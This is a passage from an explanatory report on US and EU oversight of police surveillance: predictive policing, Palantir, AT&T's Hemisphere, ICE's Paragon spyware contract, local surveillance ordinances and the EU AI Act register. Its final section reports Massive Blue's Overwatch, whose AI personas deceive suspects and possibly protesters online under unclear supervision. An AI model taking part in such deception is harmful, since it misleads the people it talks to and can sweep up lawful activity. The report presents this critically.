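Other trials were less encouraging. In Philadelphia, Ratcliffe (2020) found that property crime fell where marked cars patrolled the predicted areas, but the areas were so small that the experiment had little statistical power. A RAND trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no reduction in property crime compared with ordinary mapping of high-crime areas. Forecasts may reduce property crime modestly, but the best result comes from people with a stake in the product.

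In 2023 the news site The Markup checked PredPol's 2018 forecasts for Plainfield, New Jersey. The company had by then renamed itself Geolitica. Reporters asked several police departments for records of which predicted locations officers had visited, because a patrol might have prevented the forecast crime. Only Plainfield supplied enough data, according to The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023). Of the 23,631 predictions for places that officers had not visited, fewer than 0.5 per cent, or under 120, matched a reported crime (The Markup, *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes*, 2023).

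The Plainfield figure is hard to judge without a comparison. Car thefts and burglaries are rare in any one small box during any one shift, so even the best possible forecast would usually be wrong. A fair test would compare the software's record with an analyst's picks or a map of last month's crimes, as the Los Angeles trial did. The result is still a problem for a product that directs patrols, because officers who followed every forecast would have spent nearly all that time in places where nobody went on to report the predicted crime.

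These tests cover software from before 2020, and newer systems may do better. To find out, a city will need the kind of records that most departments The Markup approached did not have or would not release.

### Who keeps the analysis

When Chicago decided in August 2019 to shut down its programme, the police had never received the model from the Illinois Institute of Technology, so they could not have kept producing scores without the institute.

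New York's police faced a more awkward form of dependence on a vendor in 2017, when they planned to replace Palantir's software with Cobalt, a system they had developed with IBM. The department had fed arrest records, license plate reads and parking tickets into Palantir's software, which charted connections among people and crimes, and it wanted to keep that analysis after the switch. Palantir declined to provide a readable copy, claiming that this would threaten its intellectual property, according to Just Security's *Palantir Contract Dispute Exposes NYPD's Lack of Transparency*. BuzzFeed News first reported the dispute.

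Palantir had a legitimate interest in protecting its software, and a file of results could in principle reveal something about how the software works. But police had collected the underlying data with public money, and the analysis was the main thing the city had paid for. If a department cannot take its results to another supplier, each year of use makes leaving harder, because detectives would have to rebuild more old work or do without it.

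The dispute also brought the contract to public attention. The city comptroller had withheld it on security grounds, and the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, had sued for records about the police's forecasting tools. On 14 June 2017, shortly before the dispute became public, a senior police lawyer told the council that information from surveillance technology was "not shared with outside vendors". Public purchase orders showed payments to Palantir of at least $2.5 million over five years, while an internal email from 2015 gave the price as $3.5 million a year. Just Security estimated a five-year total of $17.5 million by assuming that this price never changed.

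### How the programmes ended and what replaced them

None of the three cities gave up forecasting because of a court ruling. In New Orleans, the free contract lapsed shortly before publicity made it embarrassing. Los Angeles ended LASER after protest and a poor review, and PredPol when money was short. Chicago had made no plan to pay for its scores itself, and switched them off on 1 November 2019, a month after the federal grant ran out. The inspector general's office was already reviewing the programme, so criticism may also have contributed.

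Some cities went further and banned predictive policing. Santa Cruz, California, a former PredPol customer, did so in June 2020, and New Orleans followed that December in an ordinance on surveillance technology. A ban stays in force when the police chief changes, and it prevents a department that dropped one product to save money from buying another when its budget recovers.

Much of the technology has new owners. SoundThinking, the company behind the ShotSpotter gunshot sensors, bought HunchLab, a rival forecasting product, in 2018. In 2023 it was also taking over Geolitica's staff, patents and customers, according to WIRED reporting cited in Techdirt's *ShotSpotter Looking To Compound Bad Cop Tech Ideas* (2023). EFF counted about 38 cities using PredPol in 2021. SoundThinking now sells ResourceRouter, a patrol-planning product that it still listed in March 2026. SoundThinking (2025) announced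 that its number of customers had more than doubled in 2024 and credited new features that help short-staffed forces.

Los Angeles replaced its programmes with another data-driven effort that shared many of their flaws, according to *LAPD Ended Predictive Policing Programs amid Public Outcry* (Bhuiyan, 2021). Palantir had sold forecasting software abroad before it left New Orleans. In 2016 Denmark's police and intelligence services signed a seven-year contract for software to identify potential terrorists, and the Danish parliament had to pass an exemption from data-protection rules before they could buy it. Palantir now also supplies systems to US immigration authorities.

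Crime forecasting has also become harder for city councils to spot. In 2018, SoundThinking offered forecasting software as an add-on to its gunshot sensors, which more than 100 American police agencies have used. EFF warns that a city that buys one such product can end up with a suite that elected officials never properly examined. That nearly happened in San Diego with Flock's Nova software.

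## Federal phone-data and spyware contracts: Hemisphere and Paragon

New Orleans kept Palantir's software out of its budget because it was free. Hemisphere, a service in which AT&T searched phone records for investigators, was paid for with federal money, but through an anti-drug grant that let it avoid a privacy review. The service began in 2007, and ICE is still paying for a version of it. ICE's contract with the spyware company Paragon Solutions lasted less than 16 months, and the White House froze it for most of that time under a presidential order.

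### How AT&T searched call records

AT&T developed Hemisphere on its own initiative and promoted it to drug investigators as a quick way to find leads, according to Justice Department findings that the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published in excerpts. The company's records showed who had called whom and when, but not what they said. Wyden (2023), a Democratic senator from Oregon, wrote to the attorney general that, according to a White House presentation, the records went back to 1987 and AT&T added 4 billion a day. Many of the records covered other companies' customers, because AT&T also carries calls for other networks.

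EFF reported that AT&T employees ran the Hemisphere searches from inside law-enforcement offices in Los Angeles, Houston and Atlanta, and that federal drug-control money paid their salaries. By late 2022 a single analyst in Atlanta handled every request, and any federal, state, local or tribal officer could contact that analyst directly.

When an investigator sent in a phone number, the analyst could return call records for that number and for everyone it had been in contact with. If a suspect had thrown away a phone, AT&T's software could suggest the number of the replacement, presumably by looking for a new phone that called the same people. The service could also supply location data and show whether a foreign suspect's phone had entered the United States. Results came in hours instead of months, according to The Intercept's *DEA Insiders Warned About Legality of Phone Tracking Program*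 (2025).

Investigators usually needed only an administrative subpoena, a demand for records that an agency issues without a judge's approval. In California and Texas, state law required a court order. The Justice Department later argued that Hemisphere was no different from the long-standing practice of subpoenaing phone companies. That comparison is fair for a request for one suspect's calls, but much less so for the search for a replacement phone. Jeramie Scott, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), objected that this search required AT&T to analyse other people's calls and produce a conclusion that was not in its records.

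### Paying through a drug grant

The White House's Office of National Drug Control Policy began funding Hemisphere in 2009. It sent the money through the Houston office of a grant programme for areas with heavy drug trafficking, whose board consists entirely of law-enforcement officials. Wyden wrote that if a federal agency such as the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) had paid AT&T directly, the Justice Department would have had to assess the effects on privacy and publish its findings.

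A White House paper attached to Wyden's letter lists the Hemisphere grants. They started at $1.4 million in 2009, fell to $500,000 in 2012 and stopped from 2013 to 2016, although some regional offices bought the service themselves. They resumed at $300,000 in 2017. The listed grants up to 2022 total about $6.2 million, which is a small sum for access to trillions of records.

The paper also says the Houston office and AT&T audited the service to keep it "strictly limited to counternarcotics investigations". But officials from the Houston office told Wyden's staff that searches did not have to concern drugs. The two accounts can hardly both be right, and the officials were in a better position to know because they ran the grant.

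### Keeping Hemisphere out of court

AT&T barred agencies from using Hemisphere evidence in court unless they had no other admissible evidence, according to EFF. Here a company was setting terms for the government, whereas the FBI had imposed secrecy about cell-site simulators on local police. The DEA's own instructions had much the same effect as AT&T's terms. Agents were to leave the results out of affidavits, keep them apart from official files and "parallel construct" the information before using it in court, according to *A Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Use of Administrative Subpoenas* (2019), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General (DOJ OIG).

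Suppose a dealer throws away a phone whose calls agents have been studying. An agent sends the old number to AT&T with a subpoena, and an analyst there replies that the dealer is probably using a particular new number. The agent keeps this reply out of the case file. He then subpoenas the new number's records from its carrier. Those records connect the dealer to a supplier, and the agent cites them when he applies for a warrant. The judge and the defence see a routine subpoena, with no sign of how the agent knew which number to ask about.

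DOJ OIG found nothing inherently wrong with this and compared it to confirming an informant's tip by conventional means. But AT&T's suggestions, like tips, could be wrong. A DEA analyst told the inspectors that Hemisphere was about 80 per cent accurate at identifying relevant numbers, a figure they could not confirm. At that rate, about one in five suggested numbers would have been irrelevant. Defence lawyers had no opportunity to question the method.

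DOJ OIG objected to using parallel construction to keep prosecutors from learning information they must disclose. The DEA denied doing so, but its training materials for another phone-records programme said agents could not share the results with prosecutors. DOJ OIG recommended a review of the practice in both programmes, and the department agreed.

### Doubts inside the government

In 2007 a DEA supervisor asked the agency's lawyers for "assurance" that Hemisphere had legal approval. They began a review but never reached a conclusion. The next year a senior agent emailed headquarters about "major concerns". The lawyers then approved a protocol for requests, but nobody sent it to agents in the field. In August 2010 the FBI suspended its own use of Hemisphere. It later let its agents use Hemisphere again but limited what they could request, and the government still keeps those limits secret.

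In January 2013, a DEA lawyer drafted a full analysis that concluded the programme was legal, but the agency never issued it. By then, DEA agents had used Hemisphere for more than five years without a written legal opinion, despite doubts about its legality.

The public learned of Hemisphere in September 2013, when The New York Times published the White House presentation, which a local police agency had apparently released in response to a records request. As with the FBI's simulator agreements, the government had shared the secret with so many agencies that one of them could reveal it.

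Hemisphere continued after it was exposed, although the White House suspended its grants for the programme that year. Other federal money paid for the service under a blander name, Data Analytical Services. A separate DEA programme, in which the agency collected phone records in bulk, stopped in the summer of 2013. The following year the DEA replaced it with one in which phone companies searched their own records for numbers that investigators supplied. Hemisphere worked the same way, so the government came to rely more on the arrangement that had just caused the scandal.

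Details remained scarce for another decade. EPIC sued the DEA for its records, but the agency continued to withhold the names of the companies involved and the federal agencies with access. By the time Wyden wrote to the attorney general in November 2023, the White House had resumed its grants under President Trump and again under President Biden. Wyden asked the Justice Department to release dozens of unclassified pages that it had marked "Law Enforcement Sensitive". A fuller version of the inspector general's report, released in March 2025, disclosed the doubts that had begun in 2007.

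### Whether Hemisphere still runs

In September 2024 the Biden administration told Wyden's office that it had stopped funding Hemisphere. The grant-funded programme has shut down, but AT&T is selling a very similar service to ICE. *ICE Is Paying AT&T to Dig Through a Mountain of Call Records* (Cox, 2026) describes an internal ICE document about buying access to AT&T's "raw data and experienced analysts". The product is called Data Analytics and Support Services or Data Analytical Services. Hemisphere took the latter name after its exposure, and Cox reported that the product appears to be related to the earlier programme.

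ICE paid AT&T over $2.1 million in 2025 and over $2.2 million in August 2026, on a contract that could exceed $10 million, according to Bot Mutiny's *ICE Pays AT&T for Raw Data and Analysts, 404 Media Reports* (2026), a summary of Cox's article. Each payment is larger than any annual White House grant for Hemisphere. In the ICE document, the agency expects use to increase significantly and warns that without AT&T's analysts "the capability will be lost". This is a form of entrenchment, since ICE can't take the work to another supplier when only AT&T holds the records.

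AT&T says it hands over data only in response to a valid legal order, which can be an administrative subpoena that ICE issues without a judge. Scott questioned whether the service is consistent with the Supreme Court's decisions on phone location data, including the June 2026 ruling, if the records show where people were. ICE did not answer Cox's questions and withheld the document attached to its public notice of the contract. It is unclear whether local police can still use the service.

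### Pegasus and the 2023 spyware order

Hemisphere covered call records, while spyware can read the content of messages. Paragon's main product, Graphite, lets a government break into a phone remotely and read messages in apps such as WhatsApp and Signal. These apps encrypt messages in transit, but the phone has to decrypt them for its owner, and spyware collects them there. Some attacks work without the target clicking on anything.

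The FBI had earlier bought a licence for Pegasus, a rival product from the Israeli company NSO Group, and was testing it by 2019. After The New York Times reported the purchase in January 2022, the bureau said it had only evaluated the software. Internal records that the newspaper obtained by suing the FBI showed that officials had also made advanced plans to use Pegasus in criminal investigations. The bureau decided in 2021 not to do so.

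President Biden signed an executive order on commercial spyware in March 2023, after foreign governments had used such tools against journalists, political rivals and American officials. According to NPR's *DHS says ICE has 'no relationship' with spyware maker Paragon Solutions* (2026), the order bars purchases of products that pose a significant security risk to the United States or a risk of misuse by foreign governments. Because the order does not ban all spyware, officials have to judge each product.

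### ICE's contract with Paragon

ICE signed its $2 million contract with Paragon's American subsidiary on 30 September 2024, without competing bids. 404 Media's *We're Suing ICE for Its $2 Million Spyware Contract* reported that the public description was "a fully configured proprietary solution including license, hardware, warranty, maintenance, and training". That wording did not mention spyware and could describe almost any technical product. A month later, a group of organisations asked the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), ICE's parent department, about the purchase in EPIC's *Coalition Letter to DHS* (2024).

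The White House had frozen the contract soon after ICE signed it, to decide whether it complied with the order. During the freeze, WhatsApp found that attackers had targeted about 90 of its users with Graphite, and researchers confirmed that Italian journalists and activists were among the targets. Paragon said it ended its contract with Italy's intelligence agencies after they declined its offer to help check whether they had used Graphite against a journalist.

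ICE reactivated the contract at the end of August 2025, under President Trump. By then, according to Israeli media, an American private equity firm had bought Paragon. New ownership might ease worries about a foreign supplier, but not those raised by the evidence from Italy.

ICE closed the contract on 20 January 2026, but that did not mean it had given up spyware. On 1 April its acting director, Todd Lyons, wrote to members of Congress that he had approved the purchase and use of a tool against foreign terrorist organisations that communicate through encrypted apps. He also cited the fight against fentanyl and certified that the tool complied with the 2023 order. Three House Democrats had asked about Paragon the previous October, but Lyons named neither a company nor a contract in his reply, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, which catalogues changes in immigration policy.

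In May DHS told NPR that ICE had "no relationship" with Paragon or its new owner. The department would not say whether ICE had another supplier or could still use Paragon's tools through a third party, and either would be consistent with its denial. In July Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on the Senate's homeland security committee, was still demanding to know why ICE had bought spyware, according to CBS News' *Sen. Gary Peters wants ICE to explain why it bought spyware*.

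### The lawsuit for the records

404 Media requested the Paragon records in autumn 2024. The law gives agencies 20 days to respond or explain a delay, but ICE had produced nothing a year later, so the news site sued in September 2025. 404 Media's *We Sued ICE to Get Its Spyware Contract* reports that ICE found 673 pages that might be relevant and handed over 77 in its first release, most of them heavily redacted. ICE still had to process the other 596.

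ICE blacked out much of a document on pricing, parts of the contract's objectives, and nearly all of the notes on the software's features. It cited trade secrets and law-enforcement exemptions, and let Paragon propose redactions. According to one readable passage, the product would support enforcement of "the nation's immigration and customs laws", which covers much more than the terrorists and fentanyl traffickers in Lyons's letter. In another, Paragon offers secrecy as part of the product, saying it would help customers by "minimizing the risk of exposure and attribution".

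Just Futures Law and the Center for Constitutional Rights, two legal advocacy groups, filed a second lawsuit in October 2025. Wyden and Representative Greg Casar have also asked the Government Accountability Office to examine the government's hacking tools, including what agencies tell judges when seeking approval to use them, according to Wyden's office.

### Rules the executive can lift

No federal rule required anyone to decide whether Hemisphere was lawful before agents used it. When the White House stopped its grants, the service continued on other funding or leftover money, as it did in 2021 with funds from the year before. By contrast, the spyware order stopped ICE's Paragon contract soon after ICE signed it. The order achieved more than years of doubts inside the DEA had, which shows that an executive order can work when the president wants it to.

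The Trump administration revived the contract by judging it differently under the same order. The head of ICE, the agency that wanted the tool, certified that the tool complied. People who disagreed with the decision could write letters or sue for documents, but like most executive orders, this one gives outsiders no right to enforce it in court.

The state laws in California and Texas gave stronger protection against Hemisphere because a new president could not withdraw their court-order requirements. A federal statute would also survive a change of administration, though passing one would take much longer than issuing an executive order. Wyden and Representative Andy Biggs, a Republican, have spent years pushing for a statute that would require regular inspector general reports on Hemisphere.

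## Laws that require approval or disclosure before use

More than a dozen American cities and counties have passed surveillance ordinances. Most require elected officials to approve a surveillance tool by vote before police acquire or use it. The ACLU promotes these laws under the name Community Control Over Police Surveillance, or CCOPS. In 2018 it argued that such a law would have stopped New Orleans police from using Palantir's software before residents knew about it.

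*New CCOPS on the Beat*, a report by the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (S.T.O.P.), a New York privacy group, and the law firm Hogan Lovells, counted 15 such ordinances in February 2020. It found early signs that they gave the public more information about police technology and cities more control over it. But the ordinances were new and S.T.O.P. campaigns for stronger oversight, so a later audit by San Francisco's auditors is better evidence.

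### San Francisco's procedure

San Francisco passed its ordinance in June 2019. It covers devices and software designed mainly to collect or share information that can be linked to a person or group, with 17 exemptions, including emergency dispatch systems. A department also needs approval to use data from a tool that somebody else owns.

*The City Should Consider Risk-Based Monitoring of Surveillance Technology* (San Francisco Controller's Office, 2025) describes the city's procedure for approving surveillance tools as it stood until late 2024. If the fire department wanted a drone, for example, it first had to write an impact report on what the drone would record and how staff would use the footage. The city's technology committee then used the report to draft a use policy and recommended that the Board of Supervisors, San Francisco's elected council, adopt, change or reject it. The department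 and the committee had to post both documents online at least 30 days before the Board discussed them. The Board could approve the drone only if it found that the benefits outweighed the costs and that the policy would protect civil liberties.

After approval, the department had to report every year on how it used the drone, whether it worked and what complaints it received. The city's Controller audits compliance. In an emergency that threatens death or serious injury, a department can use an unapproved tool for up to seven days, but must report the use to the Board within 60 days.

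The main penalty is a lawsuit. Anyone affected by a violation can complain in writing, and if the city does not correct the problem within 30 days, they can sue and the city has to pay their court costs.

San Diego's campaigners studied Seattle's and Oakland's ordinances when designing their own, according to Gizmodo's *San Diego Citizens Wrest Control of Surveillance Tech*. Their version adds a privacy board of community leaders and technology experts, which reviews each proposal before the public hearing and council vote (Tenth Amendment Center, 2022).

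### What San Francisco's auditors found

The auditors checked how 11 of the 22 departments with approved policies had gone through the procedure for one technology each. They also read 12 departments' annual reports for 2022 and 2023. They chose these departments for convenience rather than at random, so the results may not hold for the whole city.

Thirty-one tools the city already owned in 2019 still had no approved policy, although departments were supposed to propose one for each by 27 December 2019. The police owned 22 of the 31, including GPS trackers and reconnaissance robots. By August 2024 the city had approved 53 policies, including those for the police's plate readers and gunshot sensors.

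The ordinance gives departments little reason to hurry, because they can keep using an older tool until the Board approves or rejects a policy for it. A department that never submits a policy therefore avoids the risk of losing the tool. In June 2023 the campaign group Secure Justice formally complained that the police had missed their deadlines, and it began legal action in July 2024.

The technology committee blamed the pandemic and a shortage of staff. It had received no extra money to run the ordinance and had assigned one full-time employee to it. San Jose, a nearby city with a similar programme, had four full-time staff and one part-time.

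All 12 departments had submitted their annual reports on time, but some reports contained almost nothing. The fire department's entire account of its drones was "The technology has been used according to policy". The San Francisco police reported how many alerts their gunshot sensors had sent, but not how many were real. San Jose's report for 2023 gave both figures. Of 270 alerts, 64 per cent were gunfire, 19 per cent were false alarms, and the rest were duplicates or unexplained. A council could use San Jose's figures to decide whether to renew the contract, but could learn little from San Francisco's.

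Police had filed six reports on emergency use, two of them 8 and 45 days late. The auditors accepted the explanations for both delays but noted that no office was responsible for checking. The city might never find out if a department used a tool in an emergency and did not report it.

The audit examined whether departments followed the procedure. It did not count how often the Board refused a tool or rewrote a policy, so it cannot show how much the votes changed what police did.

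### Cost, delay and the exemptions that followed

Police and city staff have reason to complain that these laws are slow. San Francisco's Board adopted its first policy in July 2021, more than two years after it passed the ordinance. The rules were the same for every tool they covered, so a device that anonymously counts people entering a park needed as much paperwork as a drone capable of face recognition.

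In San Jose, the privacy office can approve low-risk uses with little review, and only high-risk uses go to the city council. The San Francisco auditors recommended a similar system, but the Board disagreed. It said that the technology committee already considered risk in practice, and that treating all the tools as risky kept the rules consistent across departments.

San Francisco has instead exempted some of the agencies that use the most intrusive tools. California law stops a city from interfering with investigations by the district attorney or the sheriff, who are county officers. Both wrote letters to claim exemption, the district attorney for 26 technologies and the sheriff for 22. As a result, the sheriff does not need a policy for GPS tracking, although the city's police do. Both officers argued that disclosure would help criminals avoid detection, as the FBI had argued for its nondisclosure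 agreements on cell-site simulators.

In March 2024 the city's voters approved Proposition E, which was intended to cut paperwork for the police. Police can now try a new tool for a year before proposing a policy, and then keep using it until the Board votes. They can also install public cameras with only the police chief's approval, and use drones in car chases, including drones with face recognition. The ordinance therefore largely no longer requires approval before police use a new tool. By the time the Board votes, officers may have relied on the tool for a year or more, and it will be harder to refuse.

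San Diego's council weakened its ordinance twice. In July 2022, after two years of work on the text, police asked for last-minute amendments. The council agreed by five votes to four, according to the San Diego Reader, and the final version exempted local officers serving on federal task forces. The council cut the ordinance back further after it took effect. Courthouse News reported that the privacy board lost the right to review security cameras at public facilities and a police database that US Customs and Border Protection can also see. The revision also exempted other city staff who work with federal task forces. EFF called it a "stunning reversal" of a law that the council had passed after the streetlight-camera scandal.

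There is a reasonable case for exempting a camera in a library lobby from the full procedure. The exemptions for task forces and the shared database are much harder to justify, because they remove local review from tools that connect city police to federal agencies. ICE and the Border Patrol gained access to local plate-reader data through such connections.

In some cities, proposed ordinances never reached a vote. Lawfare examined why they stalled in St. Louis, Hartford and Northampton, and pointed to opposition from mayors with strong powers. In 2019 the St. Louis mayor's office surprised the bill's sponsors with its own executive order, and the office's slow answers to the council's questions delayed the bill by at least six months. An executive order would have left the mayor in charge of the rules, much as the 2023 spyware order left the White House in charge of ICE's contract with Paragon.

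### Disclosure without a vote in New York

In 2020, New York's city council passed a weaker law, the Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act, three years after its first hearing on the idea. The council chose a weaker law partly because the city's charter limits its authority over the police, according to Restore the Fourth's *Surveillance Oversight Ordinances*. The New York City Police Department (NYPD) opposed even this law.

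Under the Act, police must post a draft policy for a new tool at least 90 days before using it. The public has 45 days to comment, and the police commissioner must consider the comments and publish a final version within another 45 days. If police add a feature to an existing tool or use it in a new way, they must publish an addendum. The inspector general for the NYPD, who works in the city's Department of Investigation, audits the policies every year and recommends changes, but nobody outside the police can refuse a tool.

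The first audit, in 2022, found that the police had "largely complied" with the Act. Biometric Update's *NYPD uses obtuse language to avoid revealing what surveillance, biometrics it deploys* reported that the audit also criticised policies so vague that police could introduce a robot such as the four-legged Digidog without telling City Hall. In April 2023, Mayor Eric Adams's administration unveiled Digidog and a launcher that fires GPS trackers at cars. City & State (2023) reported that supporters of the Act had not expected the announcement.

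The police had put Digidog under their existing policy for "situational awareness cameras" instead of writing a new one. City & State (2024) reported that the inspector general accepted that one policy could cover several "substantially similar" tools, but found that a walking robot did not qualify. San Diego's police had used similar reasoning to exempt Flock Nova. In both cities, the police themselves first decided whether a product was new.

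The audit of the NYPD's drones shows that a published policy can differ widely from practice. According to New York City Department of Investigation's *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the New York City Police* (2024), the policy said that a single technical unit operated and supervised every drone flight, but at least five other parts of the department had run their own drones. The policy also didn't mention that the drones could fly fully autonomously, make three-dimensional maps, carry two-way conversations and break windows. The police had 100 drones and had flown more than 4,000 missions in a year. The inspector general could not establish whether the flights had followed the rules, because the police supplied flight records only for the unit that patrols the subway.

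The rule on addenda should have revealed the autonomous flight feature, but it relied on the police to report it. The auditors found the feature only because they could read the drones' manuals and purchase records. Members of the public reading the policy could not have known that anything was missing.

In April 2025 the council passed three laws to close some of these gaps. Two of them put nine of the inspector general's recommendations into effect, according to S.T.O.P.'s *Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act*. Police must now publish a detailed policy for each technology, name every outside body that receives its data, and track when they share data, according to Biometric Update's *Oversight measures passed to monitor NYPD surveillance tech expansion*. Another of the three requires a public policy on face recognition and yearly audits of its use.

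New York City Council's *Local Law No. 54 of 2025* (2025) requires the police to give the Department of Investigation an itemised list of their surveillance tools whenever it asks. Every six months the police must also report which tools they have acquired or dropped, and what their contracts allow suppliers to do with the data. The law does not require anyone to publish the list. It should still make a repeat of the Digidog episode harder, because investigators no longer have to learn about a new tool from the mayor's press conference.

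Local Law 54 does not ban NDAs with vendors. A study of 14 local surveillance laws, summarised in Lawfare, found the laws promising as a complement to judicial oversight, but found that cities could do more to stop vendors from using NDAs to protect their products from scrutiny. Elected officials cannot properly judge a tool if the police have promised its maker not to describe it.

Disclosure also does little for people whom police misidentify. Police arrested Trevis Williams in April 2025 after using face recognition to investigate public lewdness in Manhattan. Williams is 6 feet 2 inches tall, and he said the man they were looking for was 5 feet 6. The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report* included his case in its December 2026 coverage of a watchdog's findings.

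### Free trials and Clearview AI

Both kinds of law assume that someone in charge of the department knows which tools its officers use. Clearview AI built a face-recognition search engine from billions of photographs copied from websites and social media, and offered free trials directly to officers. An officer could sign up by email and search for a face without a contract, a budget request or a supervisor's approval.

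In April 2021 BuzzFeed News reported that people at 1,803 public agencies had used Clearview AI's facial recognition software by February 2020. Many agency leaders had not known about it until reporters asked, and some then stopped its use.

San Francisco's ordinance covers use as well as purchase, so on paper it would apply to an officer's free trial. But a chief who does not know about the trial cannot write an impact report, and the tool will not appear on the city's inventory. To prevent this, a city needs a rule for individual officers, such as a ban on using outside search tools without written permission. It also needs a way to check whether they follow the rule, and internet records or the supplier's list of accounts could help.

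### New Orleans and Project NOLA

In December 2020, New Orleans passed an ordinance that banned predictive policing and police use of face recognition. A month earlier, The Lens had revealed that police were using face recognition despite years of denials (The Lens, *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing*).

The ban lasted about a year and a half. In July 2022, during a surge in violent crime, the council voted 4–2 to let police request face-recognition searches when investigating violent crimes. It also allowed them to use cell-site simulators (Police Magazine, 2022).

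The council added safeguards the next month but dropped the strongest one in the draft, which required a judge to approve each request. The Lens' *Council passes ‘guardrails’ ordinance on police use of facial recognition* (2022) reported that the city's criminal court judges objected, saying they needed to understand the technology better before they could approve its use. The final text only urged the court to accept information about individual cases. The judges' caution was understandable, but it left the police to approve their own requests.

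The 2022 rules suited a search in which an officer has a photograph of a suspect and asks for a match. Live face recognition instead compares every face that passes a camera with a list of wanted people and alerts officers as soon as it finds a match.

Project NOLA, a non-profit founded by former police officer Bryan Lagarde, had been running such a system in New Orleans since 2022. Bolts reported that the group buys and places the cameras, maintains the list of suspects and monitors the footage from an office on the University of New Orleans campus. Agaro (2025) reports in *Project Dystopia*, an analysis for EPIC, that the group has more than 5,000 cameras in the city, more than 200 of which can recognise faces. When a camera found a match, the system alerted police officers directly.

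The police superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, paused the alerts in April 2025 because of doubts about their legality. The Washington Post described the system the following month. Sarah Whittington of the ACLU of Louisiana told Michigan Public (2025) that the alerts broke the city's ordinance, which allowed some face recognition but not live recognition by an outside organisation. Lagarde says he had always been open about using the technology but, as with Palantir's work in the city, this kind of openness was a poor substitute for a duty to tell the council.

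The arrangement avoided most of the usual checks because the police did not own the cameras or keep the list. The ACLU points out that a private operator can also escape open-records laws. San Francisco's law would have helped because it requires departments to get approval to use data from someone else's system.

Kirkpatrick then asked the council to allow the alerts. Biometric Update's *New Orleans police seek expanded facial recognition powers amid privacy backlash* reported that she told a committee the police had seen the benefit of immediate notice. Her argument was practical, since an alert can lead officers to a wanted person before he leaves the area, while a search of old footage cannot. But Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025) reported that the council put off its decision in September, and the ACLU reports that the council ultimately refused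 to pass a law endorsing the network.

The ordinance did not prevent about three years of live alerts. But because the police were bound by it, their chief paused the alerts once they became public and had to ask for permission, which the council could refuse. When The Verge exposed the city's Palantir software in 2018, the council had no such rule to enforce.

### The European Union's register

The AI Act, which the European Union (EU) adopted in 2024, classes some uses of AI as high-risk, including many in policing, migration, education and welfare. Suppliers must register these systems in a database that the EU is building for all its member states, and public authorities must register that they use them. Much of the database will be public, so a welfare claimant could look up which system an agency uses without filing a records request.

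Article 49 of the European Union's *AI Act* (2024) requires systems used for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control to be registered in a secure, non-public section of the register, with fewer details. This includes systems used in these fields that the supplier has judged not to be high-risk. Only the European Commission and certain national authorities can see the section, so defence lawyers and reporters will be unable to check the register for the kinds of tools that police have most often hidden.

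A confidential register is still better than none. New York's inspector general and the auditors who caught the Secret Service misusing cell-site simulators both worked from records the public could not see. But such a register is useful only if the officials who read it have the staff and independence to challenge a police force.

The register also starts later than planned. The rules that decide which systems in these fields are high-risk were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 because the technical standards and the national authorities that would enforce the rules were not ready. The first standard appeared in October 2026 and the rest are still in development, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service keeps updated.

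Systems already on the market have longer to comply. A system that is on the market before December 2027 generally falls under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly after that. Its supplier can keep selling the same model. For systems meant for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030. A police force that buys a system in November 2027 could use it for more than two and a half years before the system has to comply. Suppliers update AI software often, so how long the exemption lasts will depend on which updates regulators count as significant.

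## AI agents and AI-written reports in police and immigration work

Cities wrote most surveillance ordinances with cameras, sensors and databases in mind. American police now also use AI software to draft incident reports, and immigration officers use software that suggests where to make arrests. These tools write, rank or search, and an officer decides what to do with the result. Overwatch, made by the New York company Massive Blue, goes further by using AI personas to talk to suspects online.

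### Overwatch's undercover personas

Overwatch scans social media and other open channels for possible suspects, then converses with them as an invented person, according to Criminal Legal News' *AI Honeypots*. One persona is Jason, a shy, bilingual 14-year-old of Ecuadorian descent. Another is a 25-year-old woman from Dearborn, Michigan, who speaks her Yemeni parents' dialect of Arabic and can use the encrypted app Signal. Others pose as pimps, escorts and protesters. It is unclear how closely officers supervise each conversation.

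Pinal County, Arizona, signed a $360,000 contract for up to 50 personas in three categories of investigation, with 24-hour monitoring of websites and social media. Liberty Nation reports that the state's Department of Public Safety paid for it with an anti-human-trafficking grant. Criminal Legal News puts the spending at nearly half a million dollars but does not explain the difference. Yuma County, also in Arizona, paid $10,000 for a pilot and did not renew it.

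Overwatch has an obvious appeal for police, because an officer posing as a teenager can keep up only a few conversations at once, while traffickers can reach many victims online. Massive Blue's founder said the company's main goal was to bring criminals to justice and help people who would otherwise remain trafficked. He cited the same goal as the reason for secrecy, and the company would not say which departments used Overwatch or how many arrests it had produced.

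Pinal County's elected supervisors learned little more about the programme. When Kevin Cavanaugh, then a member of the board, asked the chief deputy to explain it, the chief deputy said the details were "essentially trade secrets" and that he did not want to "tip our hand to the bad guys". The second reason might justify keeping the personas' names out of a public meeting, but it does not explain why the sheriff's office could not describe the product to the supervisors in private.

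Jason Koebler, a co-founder of 404 Media, asked Pinal County for its Massive Blue records in 2024. According to the published file of his request, *Massive Blue (Pinal County)*, the county released redacted emails in August and September. Koebler appealed, saying that attachments were missing and that the emails discussed withholding the company's initial presentations. The county asked him which records he meant and closed the request when he did not reply.

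404 Media based *This ‘College Protester’ Isn’t Real. It’s an AI-Powered Undercover Bot for Cops* on the emails and similar records from other agencies. It reported that departments near the Mexican border were paying hundreds of thousands of dollars for a tool meant to gather intelligence on "college protesters" and "radicalized" activists as well as suspected drug and human traffickers. These targets are much broader than the anti-trafficking grant suggests. Massive Blue's marketing does not prove that Pinal County used its personas on protesters, but residents had no way to find out whether it did. A persona that poses as a protest recruiter, as one of Massive Blue's does, could also collect the names of people who had only planned a lawful demonstration.

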